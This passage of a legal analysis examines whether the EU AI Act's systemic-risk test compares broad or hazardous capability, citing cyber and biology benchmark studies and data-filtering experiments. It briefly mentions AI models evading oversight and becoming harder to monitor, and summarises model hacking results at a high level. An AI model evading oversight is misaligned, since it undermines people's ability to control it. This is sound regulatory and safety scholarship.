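Under recital 111, the thresholds, tools and benchmarks for assessing high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". This is probably the most contested sentence in this part of the law.

Supporters of a broad comparison can point out that generality comes first in the wording, and that a virology test shows little about how well a model translates contracts or writes software. They can also rely on the word "predictors". A regulator could use reasoning scores to predict a danger that the scores don't measure, just as a doctor can use blood pressure to predict strokes.

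Supporters of a hazard comparison can point to the end of the recital's sentence, which mentions systemic risk. The drafters would have had no reason to add it if generality were enough. The recital calls for a strong predictor of systemic risk as well, so a benchmark that measures reasoning perfectly but reveals little about danger doesn't meet the standard.

The combined view fits the grammar best. The three items are joined by "and", so all three matter. The subject of the sentence is plural, so a set of tests could meet the requirement together, with general benchmarks predicting generality and hazard tests predicting risk. If every benchmark had to predict all three by itself, very few would qualify.

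The broad view could still be justified, even if the grammar doesn't support it, if general scores strongly predict hazardous capabilities. If the correlation between general scores and hacking scores across many models were 0.9, general scores would account for 81% of the variation in hacking scores, and a regulator could reasonably call them a strong predictor of that hazard. If the correlation were 0.5, they would account for only 25%, and a purely broad set of benchmarks would fall short of the recital's standard. The recital gives no figure for "strong", but it makes the legal case for a purely broad comparison depend on evidence about models that isn't in the text.

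Recitals can't override the articles, so a court wouldn't strike down a set of benchmarks merely because it predicted risk poorly. But the court might well use the recital to decide whether the benchmarks were "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" under Article 51(1)(a).

### Rebuttal in the Act and in the Guidelines

Article 52 and the Guidelines differ on how a provider can keep its model out of the systemic-risk class. Read literally, Article 52(2) allows a provider only to argue that its model "does not present" systemic risks despite having high-impact capabilities.

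In paragraph 34 of the Guidelines, the European Commission also accepts the argument that a model "does not or will not have high-impact capabilities". It reasons that systemic risks are, by definition, specific to those capabilities, so a model without them can't present the risks.

This reasoning gives an odd result if the comparison is broad. If Y were above the compute threshold, the Commission would have to conclude that the best hacking model on the market presents no systemic risk. That conclusion follows from the definitions, even though such a model could help someone attack a power grid. The inference makes much more sense if the comparison is of hazardous capability, because a model that lags on every serious hazard is at least less likely to cause grave harm.

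The exception in Article 52(2) itself, by contrast, tends to favour a broad comparison, because it presupposes that a model can have high-impact capabilities and yet present no systemic risk. Such a model is easy to imagine if the comparison is broad, since it could reason very well without being able to help anyone do serious damage. The exception would cover very little if high-impact capabilities were hazardous by definition, because a model would have to match the most advanced models in hacking, for example, and still present no systemic risk.

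Safeguards can't fill that gap, because the Commission considers in paragraph 40 that mitigations "are not suitable grounds for a model being excluded from classification".

Under a hazard comparison, the exception could still apply in a few cases. A model might be so slow and expensive to run that its hacking ability could never spread "at scale across the value chain", as Article 3(65) requires. Or it might match the frontier in a field where the frontier is hardly more dangerous than older models, so that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities on the reading that Hacker and colleagues adopt. Having so few cases would be consistent with the Act's use of the word "exceptionally". Even so, Article 52(2) fits best with a law that uses broad capability to decide which models enter the class and considers risk when a provider wants its model taken out.

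### What a provider has to show, and when

Other passages in the Guidelines tend to support the broad view. In paragraph 38, the European Commission treats having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst the 'most advanced models'", which describes the standing of a whole model rather than its level in one skill. In paragraph 39, it says it will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations therefore has an easier case against classification than one whose model took 2 × 10^26, even if the two models have the same test scores.

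Timing favours the broad view too. Providers must estimate a model's compute before the large pre-training run begins, and if the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two-week deadline for notification starts then. Article 52(2) lets them present their arguments "with" the notification, so they may have to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet.

The Commission accepts forecasts for this reason. A developer can train a series of smaller models, plot their benchmark scores against compute and extend the curve. If scores rise from 40% at 10^23 operations to 52% at 10^24, a straight line gives 64% at 10^25, although real curves flatten as they approach 100%. Developers could forecast automated hacking scores much the same way, but they can't hold an eight-week laboratory trial with a model they haven't trained. A strict hazard comparison would therefore leave many providers without their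 best evidence when they need it, unless the Commission let them submit it later.

The Guidelines allow for wrong forecasts. After the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. So a provider that forecasts a score of 64% and whose model then scores 85% can't rely on the original acceptance.

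Paragraph 37 sets a high standard of proof by requiring the provider to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments manifestly calling into question this presumption". The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, contains almost the same test. In 2024 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's finding that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had not met it. A gap as small as the one between Mistral Large and GPT-4o in the worked example from Hobbhahn and colleagues would hardly call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The imprecision of broad scores therefore matters less in rebuttals, because the Commission can reject borderline cases without deciding exactly where the line falls.

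The Commission doesn't have the same advantage when it designates a model, because it has to justify the decision itself. The provider has procedural rights in either case. Before rejecting a rebuttal, for example, the Commission must send a draft decision, hear the provider and give it access to the file.

The European Commission's interpretation of the Act will guide enforcement, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that accompanies the full document. But only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could hold that Article 52(2) concerns risk alone.

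### The unused power to add benchmarks

The Commission could settle much of this by adding benchmarks by delegated act under Article 51(3). The word "shall" makes this a duty, but "when necessary" leaves the Commission much room to decide when the duty arises.

Article 51(3) gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might call for a change. Both alter how much general ability a developer gets from a given amount of computing, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of broad capability. But these are only examples, and Recital 111 calls for "benchmarks and indicators for model capability". A score on a hacking test is one such indicator, so the Commission could add a hazard test if it also explained how the test helps to identify the most advanced models.

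According to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text of this year's amendments, Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by another three. If the Commission sent them an act in mid-December 2026, it would normally take effect no earlier than mid-March 2027, and possibly not until mid-June. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts.

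The Commission had not used the power when it issued the Guidelines in July 2025. It noted there that, without a delegated act, a provider would have to notify it only if training compute met a threshold, either the general one or a separate one for companies that modify an existing systemic-risk model. Model X beats the frontier at reasoning but took only 4 × 10^24 operations to train. On a broad comparison, it has high-impact capabilities and belongs in the class from the moment it acquires them, yet on the Commission's reading its provider doesn't have to notify the Commission. Article 52(1) is worded more broadly and requires notification whenever a model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), whatever its compute.

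Article 51 is unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. A delegated act that only added benchmarks could supplement the Act without changing its text, but the Commission's service desk lists only the Guidelines as a further resource on the article.

### The dispute over the threshold

The Commission has been under pressure to use this power since at least the summer of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law.

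The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter wanted a change for a different reason. In their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they say they wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, an assumption they derive from the definition of systemic risk. If many more companies crossed the threshold, the chapter's requirements would apply to providers the drafters didn't design them for.

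As Bertuzzi reported, the Commission had still not committed itself to an update by April 2026.

A higher threshold would satisfy France and Germany, and perhaps the drafters, without anyone having to decide which capabilities matter. The Commission could pick a number that leaves about ten providers in the class. It would still rank models by compute, which tracks broad capability better than it tracks any particular hazard, and a model like Y would be even further below the threshold. The drafters' other suggestion, a threshold based on capability, would force the Commission to decide which capabilities matter, because it can't set a required score without naming the test.

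Parliament and the Council could have chosen between broad and hazardous capability when they amended the Act this year, but they didn't. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changes Annexes I and VIII and adds Annex XIV, but leaves Articles 51 to 55 and Annex XIII unchanged. It also replaces parts of Article 97, which governs delegated acts, and the new wording still includes the powers under Articles 51(3) and 52(4). Parliament and the Council therefore kept the Commission's power to set benchmarks without adding further instructions. This is some evidence that they are content for the Commission to choose the tests, although the regulation was mainly about other parts of the Act.

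### Designations so far

A designation would reveal more about the Commission's view than the Guidelines do, because the Commission would have to apply the Annex to a real model and give reasons. Its pages on Articles 51 and 52 record no designation. Its recent dealings with the largest developers have concerned what they do once their models are classified as posing systemic risk. Uuk reported on 24 November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

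Those questions are all about hazards. The Commission could ask them without deciding what Article 3(64) compares, because the two companies' models are at the frontier in both broad and hazardous capability. It would have to decide before designating a model that is exceptional at hacking but ordinary at everything else.

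## Whether broad capability predicts hazardous capability

The way AI models develop, rather than the law, determines how often the Commission will meet a model that is exceptional at hacking but ordinary at everything else. If skill at hacking always rose with skill at reasoning, models like X and Y would not exist, and it would hardly matter whether the Act compared broad or hazardous capability.

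### What would count as evidence

Researchers can test many models on both kinds of ability and calculate the correlation, which is 1 when the two scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. They can also look for dissociations, where one ability changes and the other doesn't. For example, a model might get worse at hacking but not at mathematics after its developer removes hacking material from the training data.

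A high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks when it covers both weak and strong models. The scores in this table are invented.

| Model | Broad score | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 15 |
| C | 40 | 30 |
| D | 50 | 35 |
| E | 80 | 65 |
| F | 82 | 50 |
| G | 84 | 80 |
| H | 86 | 55 |

Across all eight models, the correlation is 0.93, so broad scores account for about 86% of the variation in hacking scores. Among the four strongest models, E to H, the correlation is zero. H has the best broad score, but G scores 25 points higher at hacking. Most of the overall correlation comes from the gap between the weak and strong models, which a regulator could tell apart without any study, but the Act's comparison matters for models like the strongest four.

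Correlations shrink when models' broad scores are close together, even if nothing else changes, so a low correlation among frontier models doesn't prove that the relationship between broad capability and hacking ability has weakened. Suppose a model's hacking score equals its broad score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the broad scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation is 0.93. Among frontier models whose broad scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points, it is 0.29.

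A regulator can learn more from how much hacking scores differ between models with about the same broad score. In the last example, the error is 10 points in both groups. That hardly matters for telling a frontier model from one that scores 40 points lower, but it matters a great deal when the threshold falls between two models 5 points apart.

### What ordinary benchmarks have in common

Models that do well on one ordinary benchmark tend to do well on others. In the proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues, a single component accounted for 69% of the variation between 33 models on four benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation between 156 models on ten benchmarks.

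The common factor may be weakening in frontier models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compares language models' results with those of human intelligence tests, where one factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. For 19 models released over several years, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation on five benchmarks. When Krakauer grouped the models by release date and analysed each group on four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% for the eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% for the seven released in the following six months, and to 64% for the four released after that. The average correlation between two benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.43.

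Krakauer explains that the pooled correlation is so high because it mixes early models, which are bad at everything, with late models, which are good at everything, as in the invented table. In the newest group, a second factor seems to separate tests of long chains of reasoning from tests of recall. That would make sense, since developers had begun to train some models specifically to reason at length.

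The 64% figure is weak evidence, though. Four models can yield at most three components, so the largest would account for at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks were unrelated. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. Part of the decline may also be an arithmetic effect of comparing models that are close together.

None of these benchmarks tests for a named hazard. The studies show that a single broad score summarizes ordinary ability reasonably well, which supports the method of the broad comparison. Fewer researchers have tested whether hazardous abilities follow the same factor.

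### Hazardous knowledge in 2024

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) provide the best direct evidence for the broad view in *Safetywashing*. They examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability, and they worried that companies could present an ordinary capability improvement as progress on safety.

They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve ordinary benchmarks, including mathematics problems, medical questions and tests of common sense. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. The rank correlation was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cyber. (The paper prints these figures with a minus sign because it counts more hazardous knowledge as a lower safety score.)

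The twelve ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, which is weaker than the correlation between hazardous knowledge and the capability score. This comparison slightly favors the capability score, because a combination of twelve tests contains less noise than any single test. Even so, a regulator in 2024 who knew a model's general ability could have guessed its hazardous knowledge fairly well.

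Training compute predicted hazardous knowledge about as well as the twelve benchmarks did. Across the 21 models with known or estimated compute, its correlation with hazardous knowledge was 0.911 for biology, 0.830 for chemistry and 0.857 for cyber. This supports the Act's compute presumption, at least for the models of that period.

The sample has the same weakness as the invented table. Its capability scores ran from −7.56, for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, to 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, so it trailed Mixtral by about 2% of the whole range. The study shows that large models contain more dangerous information than tiny ones, but not which of two leading models contains more.

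WMDP also tests knowledge in an exam format, as several of the ordinary benchmarks do, so some of the correlation may come from skill at taking exams. Knowing the answers is also different from being able to help a person in a laboratory. In the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with access to leading models did no better on the main measure than novices with only the internet.

Ren and colleagues also tested how well models resisted three kinds of jailbreak. In the same data, resistance had a weak negative correlation with general capability, between −0.28 and −0.43, so a high general score doesn't show that a model will refuse harmful requests. This doesn't count against the broad view, because Article 3(64) compares only models' capabilities, not their willingness to refuse.

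### Autonomy

For the ability to work alone for long periods, the link is strong and more recent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a project of the research organisation Epoch AI with Google DeepMind, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and chose the values that best fitted 1,324 published scores:

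Predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This approach lets researchers compare two models that have never been run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues then checked whether *C* predicts METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that METR had tested and used the rest to check it. *C* accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Single benchmarks did worse, with a median of 62%, and SWE-bench Verified did not help predict the time horizon at all, although it also consists of software tasks. Predictions based on broad capability should therefore combine many benchmarks rather than rely on the one that looks most relevant.

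Even this relationship is too loose to rank the best models. The top ten in the study were within about 0.2 units of capability of each other, which corresponds to a factor of about two in predicted time horizon. If we assume that the horizons of all the tested models typically differ from the average by a factor of four, the 15% of variation that the capability number leaves unexplained amounts to a typical error of a factor of 1.7, nearly as large as the gap between the first model and the tenth.

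METR's tasks are mostly ordinary technical work, so the result is weak evidence about hacking or biology. Ho and colleagues also found signs of specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If companies' priorities can shift results on ordinary tests in this way, they can presumably also shift results on tests of hazardous capabilities.

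### Kimi K3 and the gap in hacking

The evidence for hacking is more mixed. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) with 2.8 trillion parameters. AISI and its US counterpart CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model's hacking ability in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

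One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32%, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The institutes also used The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network.

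| Result | GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model | Kimi K3 | Top US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The size of the gap depends on the test. On the network, K3 got about 60% as far as the leading models. But on ExploitBench it never reached the most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. A general score might predict how far a model gets through the easier stages but not whether it reaches the stage that an attacker cares about most.

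The assessment covers only hacking, so by itself it doesn't show that K3 was further behind in hacking than in general ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) as a possible reason to expect such a difference. A developer can collect plenty of good answers to ordinary coding questions from a closed model, but much less on hacking if that model refuses requests for working attacks. Distilled models would then tend to resemble Model X, with broad scores that overstate how well they can attack a network.

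Hacking ability can also appear late and then grow quickly. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model still scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks. Broad benchmarks easily distinguished those models, but a regulator could not have used their scores to predict when the first model would succeed. Irregular found K3 considerably more reliable over long sessions than the open-weight models it had tested before.

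### Removing the hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three months later, Moonshot released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and published a rare comparison of a model trained with hacking material and one trained without it. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company extended the later stages of training. It traced this to security material in some of the general data for mid-training, a stage between the initial training and the final tuning, and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

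Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability.

The company then ran its own test on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts at arbitrary code execution. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results, including one for an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

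| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filter | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Supporters of a broad comparison can point out that the filter had little effect. Training took the unfiltered version 57 points above K3, and filtering removed 9.5 points, or about a sixth of the gain. Measured by the change in the log-odds of success, which allows for the difficulty of improving a score that is already near 100%, filtering removed about a quarter of the gain. The released model solved 81% of the tasks despite being trained without the security exercises, so most of its improvement must have come from elsewhere, and general coding practice is the obvious candidate. Someone who can read unfamiliar code, work out why it fails and test a fix already has most of the skills needed to attack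 it.

The filter still doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. If DeepSeek V4.1-Flash were the reference model for hacking, the filter would have moved the model from above the line to below it, so a modest change in ability can decide the outcome under a law that compares models with each other.

The timing of the improvement is also a problem for the broad view. According to Maier, K3 scored 55.95 on Moonshot's internal test of long coding projects, and K3.1 Pro scored 61.2. Scores on tests of different difficulty aren't strictly comparable, but no one would have expected a 48-point rise in hacking, even with the security data removed, from a 5-point rise in coding. A regulator who watched only the coding score would have thought that little had changed.

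Two limits make it hard to generalise from the experiment. First, Maier describes K3.1 Pro as built on the same base as K3 and differing mainly in its later training. The base probably retained what it had already learned about software flaws, so a filter applied from the beginning might have removed more. Second, showing that the filter separated hacking from coding would require comparing the two versions on an ordinary coding test. If the filtered version were somewhat worse at coding too, part of the 9.5 points would reflect a general loss of capability.

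On a broad comparison, K3.1 Pro looks like a frontier model. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In hacking, Moonshot places it behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If that holds and K3.1 Pro also trails in biology and autonomy, a hazard test based on parity would leave it out of the systemic-risk class, even though anyone can download it and it can exploit four in five of the real flaws in the hacking test. The broad test would include it. A hazard comparison can therefore miss a dangerous model that a broad one catches, because the hazard comparison also measures only how a model ranks against others.

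### Filtering biology data from the start

Filtering training data seems to work better on knowledge than on skill. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Before training began, they used a series of automatic filters to remove documents about dangerous biology from the data. The resulting models did far worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

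The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, much more than earlier safeguards had withstood.

Data filtering provides the clearest example of broad and hazardous capability diverging. Two models with the same scores in mathematics, reading and general science can differ greatly in what they know about pathogens if only one developer filtered the training data. A comparison of broad capability would still put both models on the same side of the systemic-risk threshold. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.875 for biology in models mostly trained on unfiltered web data, and it could fall if filtering becomes common.

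The result probably differs from Kimi's because a model has to read a fact about a virus to learn it, and a filter can remove the text that contains it. Exploiting a flaw in a program depends much more on general reasoning about code, which no developer would give up. This explanation is a plausible guess, because the two experiments also differ in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start and used models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.

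Filtering also separates broad capability from hazardous capability less completely in use than in the exam. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. How well the model uses that information depends on its general ability to read and reason. Filtering removes much of the help for a novice who relies on the model's memory, but a high broad score is still a warning that the model could help a user who has the right papers and needs them explained.

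### A cheaper model near the frontier in hacking

The broad view has a serious gap only if a real model resembles Model Y. The closest recent candidate is DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model has 552 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as Kimi K3, and costs $0.60 per million output tokens outside peak hours.

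DeepSeek's model does very well at hacking. It beat the released version of K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test. In November it had 21 complete solutions on BB Arena (2026), a benchmark on which models look for flaws in 100 private websites and programming interfaces without seeing the source code. Claude Opus 5 led with 22, and K3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 12. A difference of one solution in 100 is negligible, so DeepSeek's model was level with the leader. However, the list did not include Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, and some closed models may have lost points by refusing tasks.

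The security company Enclave had a similar result. In *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model*, Tsarimi (2026) reports that the model broke into all 11 vulnerable targets in the company's benchmark for a total of $4.65, while four targets without the flaw stayed secure. In five cases it got in by a route the designers had not planned. With only 11 targets, a model that succeeds three times in four would still get a perfect score in about one of every 24 runs of the benchmark.

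V4.1-Flash may also be at the frontier in general ability, but this is less clear. Franzen reports that DeepSeek's benchmark results put it ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, while early tests by outsiders suggested that it was good value for money but had no clear lead in intelligence. It is therefore a much milder case than Model Y, which was far behind on reasoning. A broad comparison would probably include V4.1-Flash if the reference model were near the bottom of the leading group, but might not if the reference model were at the very top.

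V4.1-Flash weakens the idea that a regulator can judge hacking ability from size or price. On BB Arena, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max produced 9 solutions and Mistral Large 4.0 produced 3, so models that cost more to build or run can perform much worse than a cheap one. Small size doesn't indicate hacking skill either, since Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, produced no solutions.

None of these results shows a general-purpose language model that leads in hacking and is mediocre at nearly everything else. This somewhat helps supporters of a broad comparison, who have to argue that such models are rare. But evaluators mostly run hazard tests on models already known for their general ability, so a model that excels mainly at hacking could exist without appearing in any test results.

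### Where a broad score is a good proxy

Autonomy is the hazardous capability that broad scores predict best. Ordinary agent benchmarks measure something close to the ability to carry out long technical projects, and results from Ho and colleagues suggest that a well-chosen combination of benchmarks predicts a model's time horizon to within a factor of about two. A separate autonomy test would mainly add precision for models near the threshold. Loss of control also depends on whether a model tries to evade oversight, which a broad score doesn't measure.

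In cyber, a broad score can separate generations of models and identify those that a regulator can safely ignore, because models far behind in coding don't complete attacks on whole networks. The score is a poor guide to hacking ability among models near the frontier, where much depends on how much security practice a model gets in the later stages of training, and companies can change that within months. Coding benchmarks for agents should predict better than knowledge tests, but Moonshot's figures show that even a coding score can stay nearly flat while hacking ability more than doubles.

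In biology, a broad capability score predicts a model's knowledge well if its developers did not filter the training data. If they did, the score overstates the hazard. It is unknown whether models with higher general scores give more practical help in a laboratory, because the trials described earlier either gave participants several models to choose from or compared people with a model to people without one. Ren and colleagues provide the only figure for chemistry here, and it is slightly lower than the one for biology. None of these studies tested harmful manipulation, so a claim that broad capability predicts it would rest on intuition.

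How well a broad score predicts hazard depends as much on the type of model as on the type of hazard. The score is most reliable for a large model trained on ordinary web data without special treatment. It tends to overstate the hazard of a model whose developer filtered its training data or distilled it from a model that refuses dangerous requests, and to understate the hazard of a model with extra training in security. It can't be calculated sensibly for a specialised biology model that doesn't take exam questions as input.

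A regulator who knew how the developer chose the data and trained the model could often tell which of these descriptions fits. The Commission can get that information in a rebuttal, but usually not for a model below the compute threshold, where a cheap model with unusual hacking skill is most likely to fall.

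## Whether hazardous capability can be measured and compared well enough for a legal decision

If the Commission can't detect a cheap model's unusual hacking skill from broad scores, it would have to measure that skill directly. A legal decision would require not only evidence that the model is dangerous but also a score for the reference model and a good reason to think that the two scores are comparable. The provider could dispute all of this in court.

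### Relative and absolute thresholds

The test in Article 3(64) is relative, because the result depends on what the most advanced models can do. AI companies mostly check for hazards against absolute thresholds, which a model reaches or misses regardless of other models. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. The risk tiers in the Code of Practice are usually absolute too, and must include at least one that the provider's model has not reached.

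These invented figures show how the two kinds of threshold can give different results. The absolute threshold is a working attack on 50 of 100 well-protected systems.

| Year | Best model on the market | Candidate | Reaches the absolute threshold? | Matches the best model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 32 | No | Yes |
| Second | 90 | 60 | Yes | No |

Under a hazard comparison, only the first candidate has high-impact capabilities, although the second can break into nearly twice as many systems.

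The first year resembles the situation before September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High". A competing model that equalled Sol at hacking would therefore have matched OpenAI's flagship without reaching the Critical threshold.

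An absolute threshold stops identifying the most advanced models once weaker models pass it too. This has already happened in virology, where the best models score more than twice the expert baseline. Companies then turn to the next threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of biology tests for the High and Critical thresholds, but its threshold tests for cybersecurity are all for Critical.

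Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be justified, but a legal classification shouldn't depend on a threshold that the regulated company can change.

Relative tests fail in a different way when scores reach the maximum. The top US models averaged 76% on ExploitBench in the comparison with Kimi K3. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. If Astra is the reference model, a candidate that makes a single mistake falls short of it. Astra scored 42.4% on another hacking test, ExploitGym, so that test can still distinguish between strong models.

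The Commission could combine fixed and relative thresholds. It would set a few fixed levels for each hazard and treat a candidate model as matching the frontier if it reaches the highest level that the leading models have reached. The threshold would rise whenever those models reached a new level, as a relative definition requires, and small differences within a level wouldn't matter. But the Commission would have to define the levels itself, because each company defines its own.

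### Who records the frontier

Article 3(64) refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models, so somebody must have measured them. Outside testers publish such measurements for broad capability. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of general tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7 and GPT-6 Astra scores 61.2. One organisation calculates both scores by the same method, so a regulator can compare them directly.

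Much of the evidence on hazards is confidential. Under the safety chapter that the European Commission published as part of the Code, a provider must send the AI Office a report with all evaluation results that help explain its model's systemic risks. The report must describe how the provider ran and scored each test, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The provider may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The public gets at most a summary, from which the provider removes sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

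The AI Office may therefore know the hazard scores of frontier models when the provider of a candidate model does not. Providers are supposed to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting a condition, but they can't tell whether their model has reached a score they haven't seen. The Commission could solve much of this problem by publishing the reference score and the test conditions while keeping the tasks secret, since knowing that a reference model completed 22 of 32 steps doesn't help anyone attack a network.

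Companies also test models that they haven't released. Anthropic's Risk Report has a section on how it covers such models, and refers to one model only as "Model 2". An unreleased research model probably can't be the reference model, because the definition in Article 3(63) excludes it. The reference model can therefore be less capable than models that companies have already tested.

### Two system cards from September 2026

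In early September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a system card, the document in which a company reports how it tested a new model. OpenAI's covers GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. Both companies used ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which gives a regulator a starting point for comparing the models. But Anthropic summarises its results by comparison with its own models, reporting that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all its cyber evaluations. That comparison does not show whether Mythos 5.1 matches Astra.

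Even where two cards give percentages for the same test, the companies may have counted differently. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as successes when it evaluated the model's capabilities. OpenAI assumed that a model that declined a task could have done it. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 10. Its score is 80% if refusals count as successes, 70% if they count as failures and about 78% if the tester leaves them out. OpenAI's choice makes sense for a company that would rather overestimate a danger than miss it, but a comparison is fair only if both models' testers count refusals the same way.

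Testing a version of a model that doesn't refuse requests gives a better measure of its hazardous capability. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology that let the company offer it to everyone. A tester who used Fable to compare hacking ability would largely measure those safeguards. Astra has a similar problem because OpenAI blocked requests to create exploits when it released the model.

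Some of the most persuasive evidence of hazardous capability comes from tests that cannot be repeated exactly on another model. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led testing, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them. After the developers fix those flaws, testers could still give the next model the old software, but its training data may include descriptions of the flaws.

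Before the release, OpenAI had said that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, citing test results and expert assessments. Being unable to rule out a capability is a sensible standard for a company deciding whether to strengthen its safeguards. The Commission couldn't use it to designate a model, because it would have to show that the model matches the frontier.
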